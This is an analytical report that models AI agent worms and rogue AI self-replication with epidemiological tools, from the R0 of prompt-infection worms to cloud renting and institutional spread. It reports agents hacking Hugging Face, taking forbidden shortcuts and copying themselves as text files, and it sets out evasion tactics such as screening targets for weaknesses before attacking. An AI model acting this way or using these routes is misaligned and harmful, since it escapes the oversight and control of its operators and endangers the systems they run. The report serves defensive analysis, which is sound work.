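Zhang and colleagues use the SIS model because a cleaned agent can catch the infection again. In their model, the share of infected agents settles at 95 to 97 percent. If owners cleaned half of all infected agents per cycle, it would settle at 37 to 58 percent. By their formula, cleaning alone could contain the worm only if owners cleaned 67 to 81 percent of infected agents in every cycle, but they conclude that it can't contain the worm at all.

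The success rates are measurements, while the five contacts, the cleaning rate and the population curves are assumptions or projections. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread in practice, because real channels carry other messages and people may notice suspicious requests.

The number of contacts could also be far higher than five. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes a forum where every agent reads every post. An infected agent there reaches all the others. With 1,000 readers, a success rate of just over 0.1 percent would raise R0 above 1.

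But agents seem to trust forum posts less than direct messages. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied texts that persuade agents to adopt an idea or perform an action and then recruit others. In their main test, agents met in pairs and lost their conversation history between meetings. Agents that had stored the text in the instructions they load each time they start infected 55 percent of those they met, so the infection would have grown if each had two meetings. Agents that had stored it in other files infected 17 percent and would have needed six meetings each.

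On a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the same methods failed to produce a text that spread. Unrelated posts diluted the message, and the agents were more suspicious. Papadopoulos and colleagues also examined activity on the real Moltbook and found several attempts to spread such texts, but no evidence that any were very successful.

### The agents that spread the most

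*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) recorded who infected whom. It simulated three communities of 30 people, in which each person had a personal assistant, and ran each community once with each of four language models. The assistants had contact only through the documents their users exchanged. Each run began with three infected documents.

Across the 12 runs, 318 of the 360 assistants caught the infection. Of these, 53 percent infected no others, while the 20 percent that infected the most others caused 69 percent of transmissions. Assistants that caught it in the first 15 time steps infected 1.66 others on average. For those infected in the next 15 steps, the average was between 0.4 and 0.9, depending on the model.

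Nobody cleaned or hardened any assistants during the runs, so R fell below 1 because the infection was running out of uninfected ones. This shortage probably lowered the early figure of 1.66 too, because a typical transmission took ten steps and many targets were already infected by then. If 1.66 were R0, the herd immunity threshold would be 40 percent. In the simplest model, however, an outbreak that reaches 88 percent of hosts has an R0 of about 2.4 and a threshold of 59 percent. The 59 percent figure is still a rough guide, because the communities were small and the researchers designed them so that outbreaks would not easily die out.

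The dispersion parameter k, which is small when a few hosts cause most infections, was 0.79 for all runs combined. That is close to the SIR model's value of 1 and far above the 0.16 estimated for SARS in Singapore. Chance explains much of the unevenness, since even if all infected assistants had been equally infectious, about 40 to 45 percent would have infected nobody and the top 20 percent would have caused just over half of transmissions.

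| Model | R for early infections | k |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 1.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | Above 1,000 |

A low k helps defenders only if they can tell in advance which agents will spread the infection most, which they often could have done here. The three largest spreaders infected 19, 16 and 12 others directly, and each had more assistants reading its documents than any other assistant in its run. Protecting such well-connected assistants first would have prevented more infections than protecting the same number at random. They were no easier to infect than the others. Among assistants with at least five turns, 93 percent of the well-connected ones and 92 percent of the others eventually caught the infection.

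The benefit would have been smaller with GPT-5.6 Luna, where no assistant infected more than three others. The estimates for each model are based on only 19 to 30 early infections, and one assistant that infected 19 others accounts for much of Kimi-K2.6's high R.

Documents can also be hubs. In one run, a single document infected 14 assistants directly over 41 time steps and led to 22 of the 30 infections. Screening the most widely shared documents might therefore be as effective as protecting the assistants that write them.

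### Why a reset may not last

Resetting an assistant doesn't remove the infected documents it has written. If it or another assistant reads one of them later, the infection returns. In one run, the infections descended from one of the original documents stopped for 23 steps and then resumed. The infectious period therefore has to include the time that documents stay in circulation.

Papadopoulos and colleagues describe a similar problem for agents that talk to each other. Once a sizable share of the agents is infected, defenders must reset most of the infected ones at once, or the ones they miss will reinfect those that were reset.

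Imperfect copying helps defenders. When agents in the AgentWorm tests passed the text on in their own messages, it became vaguer, and chains averaged 3.0 steps out of a possible five. Chains that passed through add-on packages, which carry an exact copy, averaged 4.8. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that an ideology could fade over successive agents while the text kept spreading just as well, so an infection may become less harmful without becoming less contagious.

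To help with copying, the assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* sent new documents to the attacker's server, which restored the full text. In a test without the server, on a different model, 21 percent of assistants became fully infected, compared with 32 to 73 percent in the main tests. Blocking connections to unknown servers would therefore slow such an infection but might not stop it.

### An outbreak that no attacker starts

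*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) proposes that unsafe behavior could spread in the same way without an attacker. An agent on an ordinary task takes a forbidden shortcut, and other agents read about it, adopt it and pass it on. The paper calls the first deviation a mutation. Making such deviations rarer reduces the number of introductions but doesn't lower R0.

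Wu and colleagues were responding to a July 2026 incident that METR (2026), an AI evaluation group, investigated. OpenAI agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wu and colleagues cite a figure of about 700 participating agents, but note that the agents might have found the board independently or through shared task materials, so the incident doesn't establish that the behavior spread from one agent to another.

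In this model, an agent's session is susceptible until it receives an unsafe plan. It is then exposed, and becomes infected if it acts on the plan or passes it on. It recovers when it corrects itself or when somebody isolates or resets it. Recovery gives no lasting immunity, so a reset session can become susceptible again. If all agents are alike, R0 is the number of times an infected session hands its work to another before it recovers, multiplied by the chance that the recipient adopts the plan.

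Wu and colleagues have data on only one step of this process. They gave four models 20 simulated tasks and counted how often each carried out a harmful action. The rate was 0 to 5 percent on ordinary tasks, 10 to 90 percent when a user directly requested the harmful action, and 40 to 95 percent when the model had to continue another agent's unfinished work on the same action. Every model had a higher rate with the inherited work than with the direct request.

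If the chance of transmission per handoff were 40 to 95 percent, R0 would reach 1 at between 1.1 and 2.5 handoffs per infected session. But the experiment didn't test whether the recipients would pass the plan on, and a model modified to refuse less had written the harmful histories. Wu and colleagues measured no reproduction number or recovery rate and observed no outbreak. Their findings make an epidemic of this kind plausible but don't show that R0 has exceeded 1 anywhere.

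### One model, one weakness, one fix

Agents that run the same model tend to share its weaknesses. In tests by Papadopoulos and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was completely immune to texts that infected Claude Haiku 4.5, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku. A population running only Haiku would have had no immune agents to interrupt the spread.

*Cowpox* (2025), which tests a cure that passes from agent to agent, also notes that a shared model makes a population more vulnerable. More precisely, when all agents share a model, an infection either spreads at its full rate or doesn't spread at all. Suppose an infection has an R0 of 1.8 on one model and can't infect another. If half the agents run each model and they mix at random, R is 0.9 and the infection dies out. If all agents run the same model, R is 1.8 if that model is susceptible and zero otherwise.

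Mixing models helps much less against a highly contagious infection. With a lifetime R0 of 21, making half the agents immune would leave R at 10.5. Few models may be immune anyway. Zhang and colleagues infected all five of their models with the same fixed texts. An even mixture of those models would still produce about 3.1 new infections per cycle, compared with 4.2 for the most susceptible model alone. The attack in *Share-Borne AI Virus* needed a separately tuned text for each model, which took between 109 and 4,002 test runs, so a mixed population would at least have required more tuning.

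Sharing a model also makes it possible to protect a population of agents quickly. If the developer runs the model for everyone, one update can reach all the agents at once, without their owners doing anything. With a downloadable model, each owner has to install the new version.

It is less clear how well such a fix would work. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' instructions and found that this made them almost totally immune, even to texts developed to overcome the warning. Warned agents often persuaded infected ones to delete the text. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a simulated chemical plant with seven agents. In that simulation, false memories of having refused malicious requests and warned others raised the share of runs without an explosion from 76.7 to 90 percent.

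Written warnings did much worse in the AgentWorm tests. The strictest version lowered the attacks' success rate from 65 to 37 percent, an efficacy of 43 percent. With a lifetime R0 of 21, stopping the spread would require an efficacy of at least 95 percent even if every agent had the warning. The difference in results may be due to the type of attack, since add-on packages still succeeded half the time in the AgentWorm tests, while Papadopoulos and colleagues tested persuasion by message.

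Retries weaken this kind of protection. Attacks on Kimi-K2.5 succeeded 22 percent of the time on the first attempt and 40 percent of the time within three attempts, compared with the 53 percent expected if attempts were independent. The model's own resistance is therefore partly leaky and partly all-or-nothing.

Controls outside the model were more reliable. Zhang and colleagues ran the agents' tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment that discards all changes when a session ends, and no infection took hold with any model they tested. Blocking unapproved commands prevented the immediate damage but only reduced the share of agents that passed the text on from 76 to 70 percent.

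Zhang and colleagues checked 82 public OpenClaw configuration files and found none that turned the sandbox on. They recommend turning it on by default, which could protect many agents at once, whatever model they run. But a single new way around a shared fix could expose all the agents, as with hubs that all run the same software.

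## An attacker that learns, chooses targets and cooperates

The models so far assume that an infection always spreads by the same method, that it finds its targets by chance and that its copies don't help each other. An AI could break all three assumptions.

### How an infection below the threshold can escape

In June 2017 the worm NotPetya infected computers that already had the patch for the Windows flaws it exploited. Halstead and Righetti describe how it took passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them to log in to others. The patch had made those computers immune to the exploits but not to logins with stolen passwords.

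Biologists study a similar problem in germs that pass from animals to people. Such a germ often has an R below 1 and dies out, but each case gives it a chance to change into a version with an R above 1. Antia, Regoes and colleagues, in *The role of evolution in the emergence of infectious diseases* (2003), showed that raising R can therefore make a later epidemic much more likely even if R stays below 1. Gandon, Hochberg and colleagues (2012), in *What limits the evolutionary emergence of pathogens?*, give an approximate formula for a single introduction:

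chance of an epidemic = 1/(1 − R) × (uR + mL) × (1 − 1/R*)

The first factor is the mean outbreak size. The second is the number of improved versions per case. Here u is the chance that one arises when the infection passes to a new host, m is the daily rate at which one arises within a host, and L is the infectious period in days. The third factor is the chance that an improved version with reproduction number R* doesn't die out by luck.

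The table assumes that one new infection in 1,000 produces an improved version, that none arise within a host, and that R* is 2.

| R | Mean outbreak size | Chance of an epidemic from one introduction | From 50 introductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.01% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.05% | 2.5% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.45% | 20% |

Lowering R from 0.9 to 0.5 makes an epidemic from a single introduction nine times less likely, even though at either value an epidemic requires a change that raises R above 1. Defenders therefore have a reason to go well beyond the herd immunity threshold.

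The length of the infectious period affects the risk of an epidemic even when R stays the same. Suppose that R is 0.8 and that each copy of an AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of finding a better method. If copies last 2 days, the chance of an epidemic is 0.05 percent per introduction. If they last 30 days but spread slowly enough that R is still 0.8, the chance is about 0.75 percent.

These rates could be far higher for an AI than for a germ. A germ's mutations are random, while an AI can search for a flaw deliberately, learn from failed attacks and pass what it finds to other copies.

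How much a new attack method helps the AI depends on how many hardened machines it can defeat. Suppose that R0 is 5 and that hardening 90 percent of machines has brought R down to 0.5. If the AI then finds a flaw in software that a tenth of the hardened machines run, R rises to 0.95. That is still below 1, but the mean outbreak grows from 2 machines to 20. If all the hardened machines share the flaw, R returns to 5.

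### Steps, layers and warnings

An epidemic is much less likely if the attacker needs several changes and gains nothing until it has them all. *Pathogen evolution in the emergence of infectious disease outbreaks* reproduces Antia and colleagues' results for up to four intermediate versions, in which each additional version lowers the chance. With the assumptions in the table and an R of 0.8, requiring a second change reduces the chance from 1 in 500 to 1 in 125,000. This supports layered defenses, such as patching a machine and also requiring a second approval for dangerous commands, as long as no single flaw defeats both layers.

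Hardening only some of the hosts can also help an infection adapt. *Evolutionary emergence of infectious diseases in heterogeneous host populations* describes an experiment in which researchers added about 300 viruses to each of many bacterial populations. Viruses that could overcome the bacteria's resistance were most likely to take hold when an intermediate share of the bacteria was resistant, probably because the susceptible bacteria let the virus multiply and mutate, while the resistant ones gave an advantage to mutants that could infect them. Weakly protected computers could similarly give an AI somewhere to run while it works out how to attack the others.

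Defenders may get little warning of such a change. Arinaminpathy and McLean (2009), in *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections*, simulated germs that needed three changes to reach an R of 2. In one version, R rose gradually, from 0 to 0.1, 0.9 and then 2, and the germ often caused large outbreaks that died out before the epidemic. In the other, R stayed at 0.1 until the last change raised it to 2. In one such simulation, the germ was introduced 6,173 times before an epidemic, and only 0.16 percent of the outbreaks exceeded two cases.

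A new software exploit resembles the sudden version because it can turn a failing attack into one that works on millions of machines. An alarm based on unusually large outbreaks might then go off only after the epidemic has begun.

A record of failed introductions can't rule out adaptation either. Arinaminpathy and McLean calculate how high the chance of an epidemic per introduction could be while still leaving at least a 50 percent chance that every introduction so far would have failed. After 100 failures it is about 0.7 percent, and they conclude that further failures add little information. But after 1,000 failures it is 0.07 percent. The difference matters to a defender who expects another 1,000 introductions, because at least one epidemic is almost certain at the higher rate and about as likely as not at the lower one. For computers, however, a long record loses much of its value when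 a more capable model appears.

### When every machine has the same flaw

Average coverage can hide the risk from a shared flaw. Suppose that R0 is 5 and that every machine relies on the same defense. In nine years out of ten, the defense works perfectly and R is 0. In the tenth, an attacker finds a flaw and R is 5. The average R is 0.5, the same as if one machine in ten were always unprotected. If R were always 0.5, no introduction could start a large epidemic unless the attacker improved. But in a year when R is 5, the SIR model's extinction formula implies that four out of five introductions would start one.

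Shared flaws can affect very many machines. According to Halstead and Righetti, about 400 million systems were vulnerable to EternalBlue before Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. WannaCry and NotPetya both used this leaked exploit.

In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Dan Geer and six other security specialists argued that Microsoft's dominance had made the world's computers vulnerable to the same attacks. They proposed that no operating system run on more than half the computers in critical infrastructure.

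If an attacker can exploit a flaw in only one of n equally common kinds of software, R is R0/n, as with mixed AI models. Bringing R below 1 when R0 is 100 would take more than 100 kinds. Diversity is more useful for limiting the damage. With two kinds, an attack on one can't infect more than half of the machines, however contagious it is.

The main cost is that somebody has to maintain every kind. Diversity also makes small failures more common. If each kind has an independent 10 percent chance per year of a serious flaw, the results are:

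| Kinds of software | Chance that some machines are exposed | Chance that all machines are exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.001% |

In both rows, an average of 10 percent of machines are exposed. The second row is better for society, because a flaw in a fifth of machines is much less dangerous than one in all of them. A single company may prefer the first row if one infected machine is enough to expose its secrets. The assumption of independence is also optimistic, since competing products often contain the same open-source components.

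In *Building Diverse Computer Systems* (1997), Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley proposed an easier way to diversify software, in which copies of a program behave the same but differ internally. In an early test, they added random amounts of unused space to a program's memory, which disrupted an attack that depended on the exact layout. Modern operating systems routinely randomize where they place programs in memory.

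Randomizing a program's memory layout gives leaky protection. If a program has 65,536 possible layouts and picks a new one after each failed attack, an attacker who tries ten times a second needs just under two hours on average to get in. A second flaw that reveals the layout makes guessing unnecessary. Randomization also doesn't protect against stolen passwords.

*Building pyramids against the evolutionary emergence of pathogens* distinguishes the diversity of immunity (different defenses in different hosts) from its depth (several defenses in the same host). On computers, diversity limits how many machines one new flaw can expose, while depth means an attacker needs more flaws for each machine. A company that can't afford to run several operating systems can still add depth.

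### When an attacker can reach any machine

Herd immunity protects an unhardened host only if the infection has to reach it through other hosts. People catch tetanus from bacteria in soil and dust, so an unvaccinated person is at the same risk no matter how many neighbors are vaccinated. A rogue AI that can attack any machine directly poses a similar problem, because hardening other machines doesn't block its path to an unhardened one.

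The calculation of R assumes that defenders eventually remove every copy of the AI. Suppose a network has 10,000 machines, 1,000 of them unhardened, and a copy tries ten different machines a day. If defenders remove the copy after 10 days, it will have tried only 1 percent of the machines. If it runs on a computer they can't reach, it can try all 10,000 within three years. The 9,000 hardened machines then give the unhardened ones no protection, even if no infected machine ever infects another.

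An attacker that can quickly recognize hardened machines and skip them also weakens herd immunity. Suppose that R0 is 5, that breaking into a weak machine takes a day, and that checking whether a machine is weak takes a hundredth of a day. If a share S of machines is weak, the AI has to check 1/S machines on average to find one. Each victim then takes 1 + 0.01/S days, compared with 1.01 days if all machines are weak, so

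R = 5 × 1.01/(1 + 0.01/S)

| Coverage | R if the AI spends a day on every machine | R if it checks first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 5 |
| 80% | 1 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 4.6 |
| 99% | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| 99.75% | 0.01 | 1.0 |

If the attacker checks targets for weaknesses before attacking, the herd immunity threshold rises from 80 to 99.75 percent. Some weaknesses are easy to check for, such as an old software version that a server reports to anyone who connects. Others, such as a reused password, may be undetectable until the attacker tries them.

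Defenders can exploit the attacker's preference for weak machines by setting up decoys that look like them. If there are as many decoys as weak machines, half of the break-ins hit a decoy, which roughly halves R at 90 percent coverage. Defenders also learn where the attacker is from each attack on a decoy.

Segmentation divides a network into parts with few connections between them, so an infection must again pass through intermediate hosts. Each segment then acts as a single host. Suppose a company divides its 10,000 machines into 100 segments of 100, and an intruder who enters a segment takes over every machine in it. If each infected machine infects an average of x other segments, the reproduction number for segments is 100x. To stop the spread, x must be below 0.01. If hardening and quick removal limit an outbreak to 10 machines per segment, x only has to be below 0.1.

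Inside a segment, the AI can still reach every machine directly, and it can search for the few with access to other segments instead of finding them by chance. If an administrator's computer can log in to all 100 segments, taking it over could raise the reproduction number for segments to 99. Segmentation therefore works only if no single machine or password gives access to many segments.

NotPetya spread within networks but not from one to another over the open internet. It entered through M.E.Doc, accounting software that 80 percent of Ukrainian firms used. According to Halstead and Righetti, it spread beyond Ukraine because companies such as the shipping firm Maersk had linked their Ukrainian computers to networks in other countries. They estimate the total damage at about $10 billion.

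### Copies that work together

In the basic models, an infected host does not get better at infecting others as more hosts become infected. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) examines what happens if copies of an AI become more capable as their number grows.

They begin with copies that work alone. In each time interval of length τ, every copy makes one attempt to add new copies, which succeeds with probability q. A success adds κ copies on average. In the same interval, a share μ of existing copies is lost because defenders shut them down or they run out of resources. The number of copies, N, then changes according to

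τ × dN/dt = N × (κq − μ)

The population grows only if

q > μ/κ

This is the usual epidemic threshold in different symbols. A copy lasts 1/μ intervals on average and adds κq copies in each, so its reproduction number is κq/μ. The number of copies has no effect on whether the population grows.

In the second version, all copies work on a single joint attempt in each interval. It succeeds with probability p(N), and a success adds κ new copies for every existing one. This could happen if one stolen password gave all the copies access to a large data center. The growth equation becomes

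τ × dN/dt = N × (κ × p(N) − μ)

To estimate p(N), Crawley and Tanaka treat a break-in as a search through a branching tree of possible steps. Each further step multiplies the number of paths, so doubling the number of copies lets them search only slightly deeper. They assume that each increase in depth solves the same fraction of the remaining cases. If a test group of size N_ref succeeds with probability p_ref, then

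p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) × (N/N_ref)^(−β)

Here β measures how much the copies gain from working together. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the critical population size:

N_crit = N_ref × ((1 − p_ref)/(1 − μ/κ))^(1/β)

Some populations grow only above a critical size and shrink below it. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

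In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 agents succeed 10 percent of the time, μ/κ is 20 percent and β is 0.035. The formula then gives:

| Number of copies | Chance of success | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | 0.5 |
| 463 | 20% | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 28% | 1.4 |

A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see the population shrink and might wrongly conclude that a larger population would shrink too. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but Crawley and Tanaka found no published results on cybersecurity tasks with more than 16. They recommend gradually increasing the number of agents in controlled environments and measuring how the agents' abilities change.

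They call this a toy theory and don't claim that any existing AI population is near a critical size. The value of 463 is very sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Critical population |
|---|---|
| Useful work grows more slowly than the number of copies | 1,714 |
| Useful work levels off because of a bottleneck | 550 |
| Crowding eventually reduces useful work | 761, with growth only up to 2,610 |
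| Defenders increase losses by a quarter | About 2,900 |
| Defenders double losses | About 1.7 million |

The last two rows, which follow from the formula for N_crit, suggest that faster removal could be very effective, but such large numbers depend on a curve that nobody has tested at that scale. β is also not well known. Crawley and Tanaka fitted values from 0.025 to 0.069 to results on a security benchmark, which would put the critical size between about 90 and 1,800. Each fit used only three group sizes, and the benchmark measured whether agents could exploit known flaws, not whether they could add copies.

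The most doubtful assumption is that each success adds copies in proportion to the existing population. If each success instead gave access to a fixed number of machines, additions would have an upper limit while losses kept rising with the population, so growth would eventually stop. Larger populations may also be easier to detect.

A critical size can also arise without cooperation if defenders have limited capacity. Gandon and colleagues note that when predators can eat only a limited number of animals, infected animals may survive longer if there are more of them. Suppose defenders can clean at most 100 machines a day and each copy produces 0.2 new ones a day. They can shrink an outbreak of 400 copies, which adds 80 a day, but not one of 600, which adds 120.

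A critical size makes early action more valuable. In the 463-copy example, defenders who faced 600 copies could remove 200 at once, and the remaining 400 would decline at the ordinary rate of removal. But an AI released as thousands of copies together could start above the critical size, so the failure of small outbreaks would be little evidence of how a large release would go.

New arrivals can also push a shrinking population over the critical size. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) describes an authorized population of agents that keeps producing a few unauthorized copies. Suppose the authorized population grows by 10 percent per generation, one unauthorized copy appears for every 1,000 authorized agents, and each unauthorized copy leaves 0.8 successors. The unauthorized population then settles at about one for every 300 authorized agents and also grows by 10 percent per generation,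 although its own reproduction number stays below 1. Cadotte also shows that two kinds of agents that would each decline alone can grow together if each helps the other reproduce. For example, one might be good at stealing passwords and the other at staying hidden.

### What holds attackers back

Finding a powerful new exploit is still difficult. Halstead and Righetti conclude that the main bottleneck for highly destructive worms is what they call an elite exploit, one that works on widely used software, needs no action by the user and lets the attacker run any program with high privileges. They judge that developing one is harder than all the other work on such a worm combined. Their main evidence is that WannaCry and NotPetya, the only major worm attacks since 2009, both appeared within about two and a half months of the leak of elite exploits from the US National Security Agency.

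This bottleneck keeps the number of improved versions per case low in the formula for an infection that adapts, but it may not last. In a survey that ended in January 2026, the median cybersecurity expert expected AI to enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop elite exploits by 2031, and the median forecaster with a strong record expected this by 2029. The survey had only 17 to 21 respondents per round. Halstead and Righetti consider both dates conservative given the rapid progress of AI models in 2026.

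The bottleneck may also matter less for a rogue AI than for the worms they studied. They left out worms that rewrite their own code after release, and they say that combining many weaker exploits might cause similar harm. The AI worm in the 33-machine experiment spread this way, using a different attack for each target.

Defenders can learn too. One captured attack can lead to a patch for every machine that runs the same program, although this helps less against an AI that uses a different flaw for each target.

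Defenders can also use AI to find flaws before attackers do. Halstead and Righetti asked about a policy that would give vetted defenders a new model four months before its public release. The median expert and the median forecaster both thought this policy would reduce the risk from worms, although several respondents doubted that four months would be enough. Finding a flaw early protects a machine only if its owner installs the patch before an attacker finds the same flaw.

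## Institutions and routes that hardened machines do not block

Patches can stop a rogue AI from breaking into computers, but it could still rent them, use a stolen cloud account, or persuade people and companies to run it. In 2024 METR described a threat model called rogue replication, in which AI agents earn money, use it to buy computing power, and run more copies of themselves.

### Renting computing power

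An agent that has the login to a cloud account can rent servers in minutes. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, describes an agent that rented five large Amazon servers in May 2026 to scan a hobbyists' network for its owner. A server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job, but the agent ran up a $6,531 bill in 24 hours, which Amazon later reduced to $1,894. The agent wasn't rogue, but a rogue AI with the same login could have filled those servers with copies of itself. The owner had set no spending limit. At the rate the agent was spending, a limit of $100 a day would have stopped it after about 22 minutes.

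A stolen account is useful only until its owner notices the charges. An AI that earned its own money could go on renting for longer. The number of new copies that each copy could pay for is

(daily earnings − daily running costs) × days before removal/cost of starting a copy

Suppose, for illustration, that starting a copy costs $20 and each copy lasts 30 days. A copy that earns 67 cents a day more than it spends can pay for one successor, and one with a surplus of $2 a day can pay for three. A copy that runs at a loss cannot pay for any and stops when its money runs out. Earnings per copy would probably fall as more copies competed for the same work or tried the same scams, much as a worm runs short of vulnerable machines.

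AI companies' own computers are another possible source of computing power. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. This finding concerns how an outbreak might begin and doesn't show how many further copies such agents could make.

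There are also no real outbreaks from which to estimate that number. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, points out that AI systems have already broken into other organizations' computers and broken out of their own confinement. Full escape, however, was still hypothetical in October 2026.

### Copies that travel as text files

An agent that runs on OpenClaw consists of the OpenClaw program, a language model that it usually reaches over the internet, and a few text files that define its personality and goals. Anyone can download the program, and the model can stay with the company that runs it, so copying the agent requires moving only the text files, which total about 50 kilobytes. Uploading them at 20 megabits per second takes 0.02 seconds, compared with 13 hours for the 119 gigabytes that Palisade's agents moved.

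Suppose an owner tells an agent to copy itself and leaves it unattended. The agent rents a server with the owner's cloud login, installs OpenClaw, copies its text files and starts the new agent. These steps are well within the abilities of current models, and an agent could also take them without being told to. It would not need to break into a computer or use one with an AI chip. Because text files are easy to change, the copies would come to differ, and versions that spread better would become more common.

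Such agents depend on several companies, any of which could stop them. A cloud firm can shut down the server, a model provider can refuse the requests, and a payment firm can block payments. The model provider could do the most, because it could block at once every copy that uses its model. But an agent can switch to another provider or run a downloadable model on rented chips. The agents may also be difficult to find, since many ordinary web applications also send requests to language models.

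The damage would probably be scams, spam and stolen computing time, as with computer viruses. An AI that escaped with the weights of a highly capable model would be more dangerous, because no provider could cut it off. But the text-file version requires much less skill, so it may well appear first.

### The coverage needed when hacking is one route of several

Let R_h be the number of new copies that each copy makes by hacking when no machine is hardened, and R_o the number it makes by all other routes. Hardening a share v of machines reduces only the first:

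R = R_h × (1 − v) + R_o

Setting R to 1 gives the coverage needed:

v = 1 − (1 − R_o)/R_h

The table shows the results for an R_h of 10.

| R_o | Coverage needed | Machines that can stay unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1 in 10 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 1 in 20 |
| 0.8 | 98% | 1 in 50 |
| 0.95 | 99.5% | 1 in 200 |
| 1 or more | Impossible | None |

If each copy already makes half a new copy by renting servers, hacking can add only another half before R reaches 1. If each copy makes one new copy without hacking, R can't fall below 1 even if defenders harden every machine perfectly.

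Action against the other routes is especially valuable when R_o is just below 1. For example, lowering R_o from 0.95 to 0.5 lets defenders leave ten times as many machines unprotected.

Removing copies faster reduces both R_h and R_o. With an R_h of 10 and an R_o of 1.5, hardening alone can't stop the spread. If defenders halved how long every copy lasts, R_h would fall to 5 and R_o to 0.75, and 95 percent coverage would be enough.

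But defenders may not be able to speed up removal equally everywhere. The owner of a hacked laptop wants the AI gone, but a cloud firm has less reason to investigate a customer who pays on time, and a company that chose to run the AI may refuse to shut it down. The formula leaves out these differences because it is based on the assumption that all copies spread equally well, wherever they run.

### Machines and institutions together

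Epidemiologists model populations with several kinds of host using a next-generation matrix, a table of how many new cases one infected host of each kind causes among hosts of every kind. Each entry combines the rate at which one kind of host infects another with how long the infecting host stays infectious (Brouwer 2022, *Why the Spectral Radius?*).

Here the hosts are machines and institutions. A machine counts as infected if it runs a copy of the AI, and an institution counts as infected if it supplies the AI with computers, accounts or money, knowingly or not. The values below are invented.

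| New cases | From one infected machine | From one infected institution |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 0.5 | 2 |
| Institutions | 0.2 | 0.5 |

An infected institution provides two machines on average, while only one infected machine in five brings in an institution, for example by deceiving its staff. If the AI could spread only from machine to machine, or only from institution to institution, it would die out, because each infected host would cause just 0.5 new cases of its own kind. With both kinds of host, an outbreak that starts on one machine develops like this on average:

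| Round | New machines | New institutions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.29 | 1.23 |

The first round looks like the beginning of the end, because a single machine causes only 0.7 new cases. As institutions join in, the number of new cases starts to grow, and the mix settles at about three machines for every institution. From then on, each round multiplies both columns by the same factor. That factor is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, and it is the reproduction number for the whole system. When the two within-type values are equal, it is that value plus the square root of the product of the cross values:

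R = 0.5 + √(2 × 0.2) = 1.13

If defenders halved the number of machines that each institution provides, R would be 0.5 + √(1 × 0.2), or 0.95, and the outbreak would die out. Halving the 0.2 instead would have the same effect, because only the product of the two cross values matters. Defenders could choose whichever is cheaper.

A defender who kept records only of machines would get a different number. Each infected machine leads to 0.5 others directly. It also brings in 0.2 institutions, which grow to 0.4 once they have brought in others, and these provide 0.8 machines. The total of 1.3 is the type reproduction number for machines. Kuniya (2021), in *Structure of epidemic models*, gives the general formula, which here is

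0.5 + (2 × 0.2)/(1 − 0.5) = 1.3

To stop an outbreak by protecting only one kind of host, defenders must protect a share of those hosts equal to 1 − 1/T, where T is the type reproduction number for that kind of host, according to *Individual and neighborhood based socioeconomic factors relevant for contact behaviour*. For machines that share is 23 percent, provided that a protected machine can't host the AI at all. Hardening against break-ins achieves less, because an institution can still run the AI on its own or rented computers. It reduces only the spread between machines, which must fall from 0.5 to 0.2, so defenders must harden 60 percent of machines.

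The type reproduction number for institutions is also 1.3, so protecting 23 percent of them would be enough too. In an economy with 1,000 institutions and a million machines, defenders could stop the outbreak by protecting about 230 institutions or hardening 600,000 machines.

If each infected institution infected more than one other, hardening machines alone could never stop the spread. Kuniya makes the general point that when an infection can sustain itself in one of two groups, measures restricted to the other can't control it.

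Bovine tuberculosis in Great Britain, which infects both cattle and badgers, shows how hard it can be to tell these situations apart. Most published reproduction numbers for either species are only slightly above 1. *Eliminating bovine tuberculosis in cattle and badgers* points out that such estimates can include infections that passed through the other species. In that case, neither species might be able to sustain the disease alone. But the estimates for badgers rise the longer researchers observe the badgers, which would fit a disease that persists in cattle and keeps returning to badgers. Defenders who traced an AI only from machine to machine could likewise overlook institutions that kept supplying it.

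### Do institutions catch anything?

The matrix assumes that institutions catch the AI from a single contact, as machines do. This is reasonable for fraud, where one employee who believes a false request may be enough. It is less reasonable for a cloud firm, which rents servers to an AI as it would to any customer and doesn't persuade other firms to do the same. If institutions never spread the AI to one another, the second 0.5 in the matrix would be zero, and R would be 0.93.

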